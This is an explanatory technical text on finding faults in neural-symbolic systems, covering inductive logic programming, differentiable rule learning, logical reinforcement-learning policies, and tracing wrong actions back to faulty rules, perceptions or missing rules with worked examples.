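# Diagnosing errors in neural-symbolic systems from the rules they learned

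## Logic rules, learned rules and what counts as an error

A neural-symbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols and logic rules. The network typically processes raw input, such as a camera image or a game screen, and the system then applies its rules to what the network recognised. In some of these systems a person writes the rules, while others learn them from data in a form people can read. When the system acts wrongly, someone can search for the rule responsible, change it, and see whether the behaviour improves. Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, give easier debugging as one reason to want learned behaviour in readable form.

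Inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning that Stephen Muggleton founded in 1991, learns rules from examples. Classical ILP systems handle wrongly labelled examples badly and need clean symbolic input. Evans and Grefenstette (2017) eased both limits in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* by rebuilding ILP to learn rules by gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks. Jiang and Luo based their agents on this method, called differentiable inductive logic programming (∂ILP).

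Evans and Grefenstette acknowledge in a footnote that a large program full of machine-made terms becomes hard to read, but add that it will still be easier to understand than a large tensor of floating-point numbers. That doesn't make it readable enough for diagnosis, because someone looking for a fault has to understand the rules.

### A small program, run by hand

Evans and Grefenstette illustrate logic programs with this one:

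```
edge(a,b)
edge(b,c)
edge(c,a)
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), connected(Z,Y)
```

Suppose a, b and c are towns, edge means that a direct one-way bus runs from one town to another, and connected means that a passenger can get from one to the other by bus. Edge and connected are predicates, which are named properties or relations. An atom applies a predicate to particular things, as in edge(a,b), or to variables, as in edge(X,Y). Variables are written in capital letters and can stand for any town. The three edge atoms are facts, which the program takes as given.

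The lines with an arrow are rules. The atom to the left of the arrow is the head, the atoms to the right are the body, and the comma means "and". If every atom in the body holds, the head holds. The last line means that if a direct bus runs from X to some town Z, and a passenger can get from Z to Y, then a passenger can get from X to Y. Because "connected" appears in both the head and the body, the program covers routes of any length.

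To find everything that follows from the program, one applies the rules to the known facts, adds whatever is new, and repeats. This is forward chaining. It starts from the three edge facts:

1. The rule for direct buses yields connected(a,b), connected(b,c) and connected(c,a).
2. The rule for longer routes now has something to work with. From edge(a,b) and connected(b,c) it yields connected(a,c), and in the same way connected(b,a) and connected(c,b).
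3. From edge(a,b) and connected(b,a) comes connected(a,a), a round trip. The other two towns get theirs too.
4. Nothing new appears, and the process stops.

The process had to stop because three towns allow only nine connected atoms and each round can only add atoms. Evans and Grefenstette restrict their rules to constants and variables for this reason. Function symbols, which build new terms out of old ones, could let the set of atoms grow forever.

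Each conclusion comes with a derivation, the chain of facts and rule applications that leads to it. The derivation of connected(a,a) starts from the three bus lines and goes through connected(c,a) and connected(b,a). The program alone doesn't determine whether connected(a,a) is a mistake. Someone planning routes might want round trips, while a designer who meant "can reach a different town" would call the same atom a bug.

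Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, explain two conventions that matter when reading rules. Under the closed world assumption, whatever the program does not state or derive counts as false, so no bus runs from b to a. In programs without negation, adding a rule never removes a conclusion, so a person who wants to remove connected(a,a) has to delete or narrow something already in the program.

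### Learning the rules from examples

An ILP problem consists of background facts B, positive examples P and negative examples N. A solution is a set of rules R that, together with B, derives every atom in P and no atom in N.

Evans and Grefenstette use even numbers as an example. The background facts are zero(0) and the successor relation: succ(0,1), succ(1,2), succ(2,3) and so on. The positive examples are even(0), even(2), even(4) and upwards, and the negative examples are even(1), even(3), even(5) and upwards. One solution is:

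```
even(X) ← zero(X)
even(X) ← even(Y), succ2(Y,X)
succ2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

Forward chaining derives even(0) from zero(0), and succ2(0,2) from succ(0,1) and succ(1,2). It derives even(2) from these two facts. It then derives even(4), and never derives even(n) for an odd n.

The predicate succ2 is an invented predicate, one that the learner has to create because nobody supplied it. *Turning 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton, 2020) compares invented predicates to the extra functions programmers write to avoid repeating code. Programmers pick helpful names for these functions, but Metagol, one of the ILP systems in the survey, prints its invented predicate as inv1, so the reader has to work out the meaning from the definition.

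Candidate rules can be wrong in more than one way. Cropper and Dumančić show this with an example about four people. Alice and Bob build lego for a living, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and only Alice and Claire enjoy lego. The only positive example is happy(alice), and the other three people are negative examples.

| Body of the rule for happy(A) | Who comes out happy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
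| lego_builder(A) | Alice, Bob | wrong about Bob |
| estate_agent(A) | Claire, Dave | misses Alice, wrong about Claire and Dave |
| enjoys_lego(A) | Alice, Claire | wrong about Claire |
| lego_builder(A), estate_agent(A) | nobody | misses Alice |
| lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A) | Alice | fits all four |
| estate_agent(A), enjoys_lego(A) | Claire | misses Alice, wrong about Claire |

Deriving happy(bob) is a fault of commission, where a rule derives something it should not. Failing to derive happy(alice) is a fault of omission, where no rule derives what was needed. As the estate-agent rule shows, a single bad rule can leave a program with both faults.

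Real data often contain wrong labels, so there may be no sensible rule set that fits every example. Most ILP systems therefore try to derive as many positive examples and as few negative ones as they can. Aleph, for example, by default scores a rule set by the number of positives it derives minus the number of negatives. Such a learner can work correctly and still return rules that misclassify some training examples, so an error in the printed rules need not mean that training malfunctioned.

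### Wrong by what standard

Outside the training examples, someone has to define the right conclusions. Drabent (2014), in *Correctness and completeness of logic programs*, calls this definition the specification. He recommends splitting it into the atoms a program must derive and the wider set it may derive. For example, the textbook program for joining two lists also derives statements about things that are not lists, which is harmless because nobody uses it that way. The split seems well suited to agents too, because in many situations several moves are acceptable and only a few are clearly wrong.

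A wrong conclusion and the faulty rule behind it may also sit some distance apart. Suppose bad labels led a learner to return the even-number program with a shortened last rule:

```
succ2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Y)
```

Now the program derives succ2(0,1), and from that and even(0) it derives even(1). *The Prolog debugger and declarative programming* (2019) defines an error as a clause (another word for a rule) that produces an incorrect conclusion from correct premises. By this definition the error is the succ2 rule, which derives the false atom succ2(0,1) from the true atom succ(0,1). The rule with even(1) as its head also produces a false conclusion, but only because its premise succ2(0,1) is already false.

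This verdict assumes that succ2 means "two more than". If someone decides that it means "one more than", the succ2 rule is correct and the rule that uses it to derive even numbers is wrong. This question hardly arises for predicates that a person defined, but someone has to choose a meaning for an invented predicate before anyone can tell which rule is wrong.

### From raw input to action

Many of the relevant systems are agents, which act repeatedly in an environment. An agent's policy chooses an action in each state, usually by assigning a probability to every possible action. The environment gives the agent a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. In Jiang and Luo's block-stacking tasks, the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and −0.02 for each step before that.

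Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, describe the usual construction in their system NUDGE. It has three stages, one inside the other:

policy(state) = act(reason(perceive(state)))

The perception module runs first. Its object detector lists the objects on the screen with their types and positions, and other functions convert this list into atoms. Each atom gets a valuation, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the model's confidence that the atom is true. In one of their examples, the valuations are 0.8 for type(obj1, agent), 0.6 for type(obj2, enemy) and 0.3 for closeby(obj1, obj2). The action atom jump(agent) starts at 0.

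The reasoning stage is forward chaining on these numbers in place of plain true and false, with a learned weight on each rule. An action rule has an action as its head. One from the game *Getout* looks like this, with the notation slightly simplified:

```
right(agent) ← type(O1,agent), type(O2,key), not has_key(O1), on_right(O2,O1)
```

This rule favours going right if the agent has no key and the key is to its right. Several rules may favour the same action for different reasons. The last stage scores each action by roughly the highest valuation among its rules, then converts the scores into probabilities.

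Jiang and Luo convert valuations to probabilities differently. If the valuations of all actions add up to 1 or more, each action gets its share of the total, so valuations of 0.9 and 0.6 become probabilities of 60% and 40%. If they add up to less than 1, the method spreads the shortfall evenly over all actions. In a state that no rule covers, every valuation is 0, so every action is equally likely. In the block tasks, which have 25 possible moves, each move then has a probability of 4%. An agent with a missing rule therefore moves at random in such a state, and an observer who sees one strange move might easily look for a bad rule that does not exist.

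Reward is also a poor guide to what counts as an error, because it measures the outcome of an action and not the reasons for it. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRAIL* that neural agents playing the Atari game *Pong* often learn to follow the opponent's position instead of the ball. This habit can earn points as long as the game stays the same, so reward alone doesn't reveal the fault until a slight change to the game exposes it.

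### What a diagnosis has to deliver

Software engineers have thought about diagnosis for longer than machine-learning researchers have. In *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller treats a diagnosis as a scientific theory that must explain the observed failure and predict new observations, such as the failure disappearing after a particular fix.

Locating the faulty line of code does not fully explain an error. *How Execution Features Relate to Failures* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a function, middle(x, y, z), that should return the middle of three numbers. Given 2, 1 and 3, it returns 1 instead of 2. In the original tests, line 6 runs only in the failing case, which correctly suggests that the fault is there. But line 6 also runs in an added test, middle(1, 1, 3), and the result is right. The paper's method narrows the condition for failure to line 6 running when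 y is less than x. From this, a developer can see that line 6 returns y where it should return x.

For a system with learned rules, a useful diagnosis has to supply the same kind of information:

- the location of the fault
- the reason it produces the wrong action
- the other situations it will affect
- a change that removes it

In the faulty even-number program, the error is in the succ2 rule, which steps forward by one instead of two. It affects every odd number and anything else that uses succ2. Restoring the second succ atom in the rule's body removes the error. Zeller adds that in more complex programs someone must still check that a fix does not introduce new problems. This check is important for rules because several conclusions may depend on the same one.

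An error can lie in a rule or elsewhere in the system. Suppose the *Getout* agent walks left while the key lies to its right. The perception module may have put the key on the wrong side. The rule for fetching the key may be wrong, with on_left where it should have on_right, or there may be no such rule. Training may have given another rule, such as one for avoiding enemies, so much weight that it overrides a sound rule for fetching the key. Or the agent may lack a predicate needed to state the right condition.

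Perception alone can cause failures. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tests a system in which a vision-language model recognises concepts in an image and a logic circuit containing the true rules computes the answer. Deliberately corrupting the concept labels fed to the circuit lowered its accuracy, and more corruption lowered it further, although every rule was correct. Errors can also come from what a predicate measures. Shindo and colleagues note that in the game *Kangaroo*, being "left of" a ladder only helps if the player stands on the same platform, whereas in *Seaquest* the player can be left of a diver at any height. An agent that used the *Seaquest* version in *Kangaroo* would head for ladders it could not reach, even though the rule looks sensible as written.

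Missing predicates are perhaps the hardest errors to notice, because no line of the printed program is false. In Jiang and Luo's block world, the agent may move a block only if nothing is on top of it. Their rule language has no "not", so a learner given only facts about which block is on which cannot express "nothing is on this block", however long it trains, so Jiang and Luo had to supply the predicate top(X).

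## How differentiable inductive logic programming learns its rules

One classical way to learn a logic program is to write out many candidate rules, give each one an on/off switch, and search for a setting of the switches that fits the examples. Evans and Grefenstette replaced the switches with adjustable weights, so that gradient descent can gradually strengthen or weaken a rule. Their method, ∂ILP, appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in a journal in 2018.

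### Writing out the candidates

The user first chooses rule templates. Each template sets how many variables the body may contain beyond those in the head, and whether the body may use learned predicates or only those in the background facts. The user also chooses how many invented predicates to allow, how many arguments each one takes, and how many rounds of forward chaining to run.

∂ILP then generates every rule that fits a template. Each rule's body has exactly two atoms, so a rule that needs only one atom repeats it. The generator discards a rule if a variable in the head is missing from the body, if the head also appears in the body, or if the rule differs from another candidate only in the order of its body atoms. No rule may name a particular object or number.

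In a small example, Evans and Grefenstette supply the facts p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,d). The predicate to learn, q, should link each item to every later one in the chain. A template with no extra variables and only background predicates produces 8 candidates. A template with one extra variable and a learned predicate in the body produces 58. The correct program takes one rule from each list:

```
q(X,Y) ← p(X,Y), p(X,Y)
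q(X,Y) ← p(X,Z), q(Z,Y)
```

These rules have the same form as the bus rules, with p for a direct bus and q for a route of any length.

∂ILP normally defines each learned predicate with two rules, one from each of two templates, and it weights pairs of rules instead of single rules. This example has 8 × 58 = 464 pairs. If a predicate needs three rules, or a rule needs three atoms in its body, the extra part has to go into an invented predicate. Some invented predicates in a printed program may therefore represent no useful concept and exist only to get around these size limits.

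Templates can also cause errors by excluding the right rule. If the rule needs two extra variables and the template allows only one, the rule is not among the candidates, so training can't find it. Someone who sees only the printed program can't tell whether training rejected the rule or the template excluded it.

### Applying a rule to uncertain facts

For each learned predicate, ∂ILP stores a table of raw scores, one for each pair of candidate rules. The softmax function converts these scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

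```
weight of a pair = exp(score of the pair) / sum of exp(score) over all pairs
```

When all 464 scores are equal, each pair has a weight of about 0.002. If the other 463 scores stay equal, a pair needs a score about 6.1 higher than theirs to reach a weight of 0.5. Evans and Grefenstette interpret the weight as the probability that the pair is the right definition of the predicate. Because the weights must add up to 1, a pair's weight can rise just because the scores of other pairs fell.

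∂ILP also turns each rule into a calculation on valuations. Take the rule r(X,Y) ← p(X,Z), q(Z,Y) and two objects, a and b. Suppose the valuations are 1.0 for p(a,a), 0.9 for p(a,b), 0.1 for q(a,a), 0.2 for q(b,a) and 0.8 for q(b,b), with 0 for every other atom. To find the valuation of r(a,b), ∂ILP tries each object as Z and multiplies the valuations of the two body atoms:

- If Z is a, p(a,a) × q(a,b) = 1.0 × 0 = 0.
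- If Z is b, p(a,b) × q(b,b) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

It keeps the maximum, so r(a,b) gets 0.72. For r(a,a), the two products are 0.1 and 0.18, so it gets 0.18. Both r(b,a) and r(b,b) get 0 because p(b,a) and p(b,b) are 0.

Since only the maximum counts, a person can trace the 0.72 to two facts, p(a,b) and q(b,b). If r(a,b) is false, those are the facts to check before concluding that the rule is wrong.

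Multiplication is one way to express "and" with numbers. Another is to take the smaller value, which for 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.8. A small change to the larger value then has no effect on the result, so training gets no signal about that value. A third way, from the logician Łukasiewicz, is to add the two values and subtract 1, with a floor of 0. This gives no signal when the values add to less than 1. Evans and Grefenstette tried all three and found that multiplication worked best overall. On learning who is someone's grandparent, for example, 96.5% of runs succeeded with multiplication, 61% with the smaller value and none with Łukasiewicz's version.

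### Combining rules over several rounds

A round of forward chaining combines the candidates as follows:

1. For each pair, ∂ILP applies both rules and keeps the higher valuation for each atom.
2. It averages these results over all pairs, using the weights.
3. It joins the average y to the atom's previous valuation x by the formula x + y − xy.

Suppose the rule for r belongs to a pair with a weight of 0.75, and no other pair supports r(a,b). The first round gives r(a,b) a valuation of 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54. In the second round the rule produces 0.54 again, and the formula combines the two values into 0.54 + 0.54 − 0.29 = 0.79. After a third round the valuation is 0.90.

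The valuation rose without new evidence because the formula counts each repetition as additional support. A high valuation in ∂ILP therefore doesn't prove that the rule behind it has a high weight or that the facts were certain. The result also depends on the number of rounds, which the user sets.

Keeping the larger of x and y would avoid this inflation. Evans and Grefenstette tried that first, but it weakened the training signal. On one version of the even-number task, 34% of runs succeeded with the maximum, compared with 100% with x + y − xy.

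### Training

Each training example is an atom with the label 1 for true or 0 for false. ∂ILP runs all its rounds, looks up the final valuation v of that atom and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(v) for a positive example and −ln(1 − v) for a negative one. A valuation of 0.72 gives a loss of 0.33 if the atom is true and 1.27 if it is false. Gradient descent then adjusts the raw scores to reduce the loss.

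In the basic system, nothing else changes during training, including the candidates, the background facts and the arithmetic. If a background fact is wrong, training can't correct it and can at most find rules that compensate for it.

Evans and Grefenstette train for 6,000 steps from random starting scores, with a random subset of the examples at each step. Where they can, they supply several small worlds instead of one. To teach ∂ILP to identify which nodes of a graph lie on a cycle, they use two graphs, so that it is less likely to learn a rule that depends on an accidental feature of one of them.

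∂ILP cannot memorise individual cases because its rules contain variables and no constants. The ∂ILP paper calls it "doomed to generalise". This helps when the rules are right. For example, the rules of one program trained on the numbers 0 to 6 work for any larger number. A wrong rule generalises just as widely, so one observed error usually indicates a whole class of errors.

### Getting a readable program out

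Training produces a weight for every candidate rather than a program. To extract a program, Evans and Grefenstette print every rule whose probability is above 0.1, a threshold they call arbitrary.

If one pair of rules has nearly all the weight, the printed definition contains just those two rules. If three pairs have weights of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.09, with the rest spread thinly over other pairs, the printout shows rules from the two leading pairs side by side. It may omit the pair at 0.09, although the model still uses it.

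Entropy measures how widely the solution's weight is spread across pairs. It is the sum of −w × ln(w) over all weights w. If one pair has a weight of 1, the entropy is 0. Two pairs at 0.5 each give 0.69, and 464 equal pairs give 6.14. On tasks without wrong labels, ∂ILP reaches zero entropy unless training gets stuck.

High entropy is a useful warning of a fault, but low entropy shows only that training settled on one definition, which may still be wrong. Evans and Grefenstette give the example of swapping all the labels in the even-number task, after which ∂ILP learns a rule for odd numbers with an entropy of 0. The entropy can be higher when half the labels are wrong than when all of them are.

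Even a clean program takes some care to read. For Fizz, the task of recognising multiples of 3, one learned program is:

```
target(X) ← zero(X)
target(X) ← target(Y), pred1(Y,X)
pred1(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), pred2(Z,Y)
pred2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

The rule for pred2 is the same as the rule for succ2, so pred2(X,Y) means that Y is two more than X, and pred1(X,Y) means that Y is three more than X. The program starts at 0 and moves up in threes. Evans and Grefenstette describe both invented predicates backwards, with X as the larger number, but use them correctly in the next task.

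The same training data can also lead to programs that differ greatly in readability. In another experiment, ∂ILP had to determine whether the digit in the left image was smaller than the digit in the right image. One run produced an invented predicate that means "less than". Another produced a program that counts up from the left digit one number at a time and checks whether the right digit is among the numbers reached. Both programs are correct, but someone looking for a fault in the second would have far more to work out.

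### How well it worked

Evans and Grefenstette tested ∂ILP on 20 small tasks involving arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs. They ran each task 200 times from different random starting scores and counted a run as successful if its mean squared error on new data was below 0.0001. Eleven tasks succeeded in every run. Others depended heavily on the starting point:

| Task | What the program must recognise | Successful runs |
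|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | the number just before another | 100% |
| Cyclic | a node with a path back to itself | 100% |
| Uncle | someone's uncle | 70% |
| Even, with a "two more than" predicate | even numbers | 48.5% |
| Buzz | multiples of 5 | 14% |
| Fizz | multiples of 3 | 10% |

A run can fail on a task that the system is able to learn. Evans and Grefenstette suggest running the training many times, say 100, and keeping the model with the lowest training loss. If 10% of runs succeed, a hundred independent runs will almost certainly include a good one. A bad rule may therefore be the result of unlucky initial weights, and retraining is an easy way to check.

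They also compared ∂ILP with Metagol, with a 24-hour limit per task. Metagol solved 17 of the 20 tasks and ran into infinite loops on the other three, where the data contained cycles. ∂ILP solved all 20 in at least some runs. The two systems need different kinds of templates, so the comparison is only approximate.

In a smaller set of tests, Evans and Grefenstette mislabelled a share of the examples in six tasks and kept the same wrong labels throughout training. With 10% of the labels wrong, they report perfect answers on five of the six tasks. Their detailed figures give an error of exactly 0 on four tasks, 0.005 on connectedness and 0.065 on the son relation, so they seem to have counted 0.005 as perfect. With 20% wrong, the errors ranged from 0.005 to 0.171. For comparison, a system that always answered 0.5 would have an error of 0.25.

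They presented this tolerance as an advantage over traditional ILP, but rule learners can also tolerate wrong labels without gradient descent. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, describe ILASP3, a system that finds the program with the lowest sum of its length and a penalty for each example it gets wrong. In one test, the task was to learn which graphs have a tour that visits every node once and returns to the start. With enough examples, ILASP3's average accuracy was well over 90% even when 20% of the labels were wrong. Law and colleagues also report higher accuracy on many datasets than earlier systems, including a differentiable one.

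Gradient descent more clearly adds a connection to neural networks. Evans and Grefenstette attached ∂ILP to an image classifier they had already trained on handwritten digits. For a picture of a 2, the classifier might produce valuations of 0.8 for 2 and 0.1 each for 4 and 5, and ∂ILP then applies its rules to those valuations. On the less-than task, ∂ILP still did well when training left out 70% of the possible digit pairs, while a plain neural network got steadily worse as more pairs were left out.

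### Why the tasks stayed small

∂ILP handles only predicates with at most two arguments. A statement such as "a is between b and c" needs three, so a user would have to break it up. The limit keeps memory use down, because the system stores intermediate results for every pair of rules and every possible atom.

Evans and Grefenstette give formulas for the memory required. In the example with 464 pairs, two predicates and four objects, the largest set of intermediate results contains up to about 184,000 numbers. With 40 objects, it contains about 178 million, almost a thousand times as many. Memory use would grow even faster with predicates that take three arguments.

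Evans and Grefenstette regard the need for templates as the main weakness of existing ILP systems, including their own, because a person who designs a template can build part of the answer into it. They tried going through templates automatically, starting with the simplest, but this worked only with a large cluster of machines. Their templates are less restrictive than Metagol's, which specify exactly where each variable goes and what form a recursive rule takes.

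### From learned rules to actions

In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Luo adapted ∂ILP to agents that learn from rewards instead of labelled examples. They put weights on single rules instead of pairs, which reduces the number of weights from 464 to 66 in the example with 8 and 58 candidates. Evans and Grefenstette had also started with single-rule weights, but reluctantly gave them up. Their early version kept only the highest result when two rules supported the same predicate, so one rule's conclusions could overwrite the other's, and training got stuck on harder tasks. Jiang and Luo combined the results with x + y − xy, so both rules contribute. All their experiments needed less than 10 GB of memory, and a predicate could have more or fewer than two rules.

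They also changed the formula so that, after each round, it adds back the starting facts instead of the previous round's conclusions. Repetition alone therefore no longer raises a valuation. If an action rule has a weight of 0.9 and depends on an invented predicate whose only rule also has a weight of 0.9, the action's valuation can't exceed 0.81 unless another rule supports the action.

In symbols, with S for the sum of all action valuations and n for the number of actions, the agent's conversion of valuations into probabilities is:

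```
if S ≥ 1:  probability of an action = its valuation / S
if S < 1:  probability of an action = its valuation + (1 − S) / n
```

A simpler method would always divide by S. Suppose that in the block world, which has 25 moves, one good move has a valuation of 0.09, one bad move has 0.01 and the rest have 0. Dividing by S gives the good move a probability of 90%. Jiang and Luo's formula gives it 12.6%, because it spreads the missing 0.90 evenly over all 25 moves. Under their formula, the good move needs a valuation of about 0.90 to reach a probability of 90%.

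That difference explains their remark that plain normalisation leads to "tricky policies". Under plain normalisation, the agent only has to value good actions more than bad ones, even if all the valuations are tiny. Nothing in training then pushes the right rules towards a weight of 1. The agent may behave well while its policy depends on small differences among many weak rules, which nobody could read as a program. If weak valuations instead lead to random moves that lose reward, training has to produce a few strong rules. Jiang and Luo report that in practice this was crucial for getting policies that people could interpret and that worked in new situations.

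The gain in readability comes with less reliable behaviour. Even a correct rule with a weight of 0.95 leaves some probability of random moves, so an agent with a sound policy will occasionally make an odd one.

### What later systems changed

Much of the later work tries to avoid listing every possible rule. *Differentiable Logic Machines* (Zimmer, Feng and colleagues, 2021) puts the weights on predicates. An "and" unit has two slots, each holding a weighted mix of all available predicates, and it multiplies the two mixes together. With 20 predicates, that takes 40 weights, while a separate candidate for every ordered pair would take 400. The units form layers, so later ones can build on the conditions earlier ones define.

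A slot is readable only if one predicate has nearly all its weight. If the weight is split equally between "red" and "small", the slot computes the average of the two, which doesn't correspond to any ordinary rule. Zimmer and colleagues therefore use training techniques that push each slot towards a single predicate. They also add negation and quantifiers ("for some Y", "for every Y"), so a system can express "nothing is on this block", the condition that Jiang and Luo had to supply by hand.

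NUDGE, the agent system by Delfosse and colleagues, also assigns weights to whole rules but selects the candidates differently. It uses a neural agent already trained on the task to guide the search for promising rules, then trains the weights of the rules it keeps. This leaves far fewer candidates, but a flaw in the neural agent's behavior could influence which rules are available.

In *ANDRE*, Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) do without rule templates. For each available predicate, their system chooses whether to include it in the rule, include its negation, or leave it out. It also replaces multiplication, which gives long conditions low values even when each part is fairly certain. For example, four atoms at 0.8 multiply to 0.41. ANDRE instead takes a weighted average in which the smallest values count most, so the same four atoms give 0.80. For the values 0.9 and 0.8 from the earlier example,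 its usual setting gives 0.81 instead of 0.72. When Sharifi and colleagues put multiplication back in, average accuracy on their synthetic tests fell from 92% to 76%.

ANDRE also uses a different test for printing its rules. For each predicate, it prints the most likely of the three options if the entropy of the choice is at most 0.4, and otherwise leaves the predicate out. A choice with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 just passes, while 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 fails. For data with wrong labels, the limit rises to 0.8, and both would pass. Dropping an uncertain condition makes a printed rule broader, so a rule that looks too general may have lost a condition at this step.

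To test the effect of wrong labels, Sharifi and colleagues generated data from three known rule sets and flipped between 5% and 45% of the labels. ANDRE recovered the correct rules in 9 of 14 settings. DFORL, a differentiable learner that Gao and colleagues published in 2024, recovered them in 1. ANDRE failed once the share of wrong labels reached 30% for the simplest rule set, 35% for the next and 20% for the most complex. These rules contained no variables or invented predicates, and the test did not include ∂ILP, so the result is weak evidence of how ANDRE and ∂ILP would compare on a task like Fizz.

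Sharifi and colleagues report full accuracy for ANDRE on ten classical ILP tasks. Their comparison lists ∂ILP with an accuracy of 0% on even numbers, although Evans and Grefenstette solved two forms of that task with it. The set-ups may have differed. ANDRE works best with fairly shallow rules, and the user must first convert relational data into a flat table of candidate conditions.

High accuracy did not guarantee sensible rules either. On a dataset about countries and regions, one of the rules that Sharifi and colleagues extracted was:

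```
locatedIn(X1,X2) ← neighborOf(X1,X3), neighborOf(X2,X3)
```

This rule implies that France is located in Germany, because both border Belgium. It was 99.28% accurate on the evaluation data, as were four other rules for the same predicate. This is probably because there are very few pairs in which one place is located in the other, so a rule that seldom applies can get nearly every label right.

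## Tracing a wrong action back to a rule

A rule that puts France in Germany is easy to spot on the page. Most faulty rules look more plausible than that, and someone who has watched an agent do the wrong thing needs to know which rule produced that particular action. The agent computes its actions from atoms and weights, so a person can redo the calculation and work backwards:

1. Record the state in which the agent acted, with the valuation of every atom.
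2. List the rules that support the action it took. For each one, multiply the rule's weight by the value of its body.
3. Where a body contains an invented predicate, find the rules for that predicate and treat them the same way, until only background facts and atoms from the perception module remain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the action the agent should have taken.
5. Classify the fault. Either a rule derived something it should not have (commission), or no rule derived what was needed (omission), or the rules are sound and an atom is wrong.
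6. Delete or edit the suspect rule, rerun the agent from the same state, and see whether the action changes.

Step 4 is easy to skip, but it matters because actions compete with each other. An agent may do the wrong thing because the rule for it is too strong or because the rule for the right thing is too weak, and the calculation for the wrong action looks the same in both cases.

### Two traffic lights

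Here is a constructed example. A self-driving car has learned two rules, printed with their weights:

```
0.95   stop ← red(X), ahead(X)
0.90   go   ← green(X), inView(X)
```

The car comes to a junction. Light a is red and faces the car's own lane. Light b is green and faces a side road, but the camera can see it. The perception module gives 0.98 for red(a), 0.97 for ahead(a), 0.99 for green(b), 1 for inView(b) and 0.02 for ahead(b). All other colour valuations are 0.

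```
stop:  0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.903
go:    0.90 × 0.99 × 1    = 0.891
```

With Jiang and Luo's formula for turning valuations into probabilities, the car goes about half the time. All the atoms are correct, and so is the rule for stopping. The body of the rule for going is true because a green light is in view, but going is wrong, which makes this a fault of commission.

Deleting that rule cuts the chance of going at the red light to about 5%, but it also removes the car's reason to go at a green light in its own lane, so it goes only half the time there. Replacing inView(X) with ahead(X) works better. The valuation of go at the red light falls to 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.018, and the chance of going falls to about 6%. About four of those six percentage points come from the shortfall that the formula spreads over all actions, rather than from the edited rule.

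Even with the corrected rule, glare on the camera could reduce red(a) to 0.10. The valuation of stop would then drop to 0.092, and the car would go 46% of the time. Editing the rules again would be a mistake, because the fault is in perception. If the perception module also misclassified the red light as green, with green(a) at 0.90, the car would go 85% of the time, and the trace would lead to the rule for going. That rule would still be sound, because the error would come from a false atom in its body.

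Finally, suppose the only light is amber. The fault here is one of omission, because no rule mentions amber. Both valuations are therefore 0, and the car goes half the time.

| Situation | stop | go | Chance of going | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ahead, original rules | 0.903 | 0.891 | 50% | rule for going |
| Red ahead, rule for going deleted | 0.903 | 0 | 5% | none here, but a gap at green lights |
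| Red ahead, inView replaced by ahead | 0.903 | 0.018 | 6% | none |
| The same, with red(a) at 0.10 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 46% | perception |
| Amber only, corrected rules | 0 | 0 | 50% | missing rule |

A bad rule, a misread light and a missing rule each makes the car go about half the time. Someone who only watched the car could not tell these faults apart, but someone who read the valuations could do so immediately.

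The way an agent picks its action can also hide a fault. A car that always took the action with the higher valuation would stop at the first junction, because stopping has a valuation of 0.903 and going has 0.891. If red(a) fell from 0.98 to 0.96, the same car would go. Close calls are therefore worth tracing as well as errors.

### Why there is a faulty rule to find

Working backwards like this has a firm basis in logic where every atom is either true or false. Ehud Shapiro proposed the method, known as algorithmic or declarative debugging, for logic programs in 1982 and developed it in a doctoral thesis. Shapiro also built it into an early rule learner, which used it to find the incorrect rule whenever its current rules derived a negative example.

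If a finite derivation starts only from true facts but ends in a false conclusion, at least one rule application in it has a true body and a false head.

The proof starts at the false conclusion. The starting facts are all true, so a rule must have produced this conclusion. If every atom in that rule's body is true, the search is over. Otherwise, some atom in the body is false, and the same reasoning applies to it. Each step goes further back in a finite derivation, so the search must end, and it can end only at a rule application with a true body and a false head.

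According to *A three-valued semantics for logic programmers*, Shapiro's work was the first to identify this class of bug. The argument also works in reverse. If someone checks every rule application in the derivation of a false conclusion and finds them all correct, at least one starting fact must be false. In a neural-symbolic system, that fact would come from the perception module or the background facts.

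An algorithmic debugger has to ask a person (or some other source of correct answers) which atoms are true. Caballero, Riesco and Silva (2017), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging*, retell an example of Shapiro's in which a program should sort the list [2,1] but returns it unchanged. The program takes out the first number, 2, and splits the rest into numbers up to 2 and numbers above 2. The debugger asks whether 1 belongs among the numbers above 2, and the person answers no. It then asks whether an empty list splits into two empty lists, and the person answers yes. Those two answers are enough to identify the faulty rule, which puts a number in the "above" list without checking that the number is larger.

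Answering "yes" to a true atom can discard mistakes in its derivation, but the search can still find an error. In the faulty even-number program from earlier, where succ2 steps forward by one instead of two, the derivation of even(3) goes through even(2), which is true but was reached through even(1), which is false. Accepting even(2) therefore discards the mistakes beneath it. The search still succeeds because even(3) also depends on succ2(2,3), which is false and comes directly from the true fact succ(2,3). Caballero and colleagues state the general result that discarding everything beneath a true atom always leaves at least one faulty step elsewhere.

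The method can narrow the fault down only to a whole rule. Drabent (2023), in *On Feasibility of Declarative Diagnosis*, explains that different ways of correcting a wrong rule leave different parts of it unchanged, so nobody can consistently call one part the error. At the junction, replacing inView(X) with ahead(X) solves the problem, and so does adding ahead(X) as a third condition.

### How many questions it takes

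The simplest strategy is to check the atoms one by one from the bottom of the derivation up. Shapiro's better strategy, divide and query, checks an atom whose own derivation contains about half of the atoms still under suspicion. The search then continues inside that derivation if the atom is wrong and outside it if the atom is correct.

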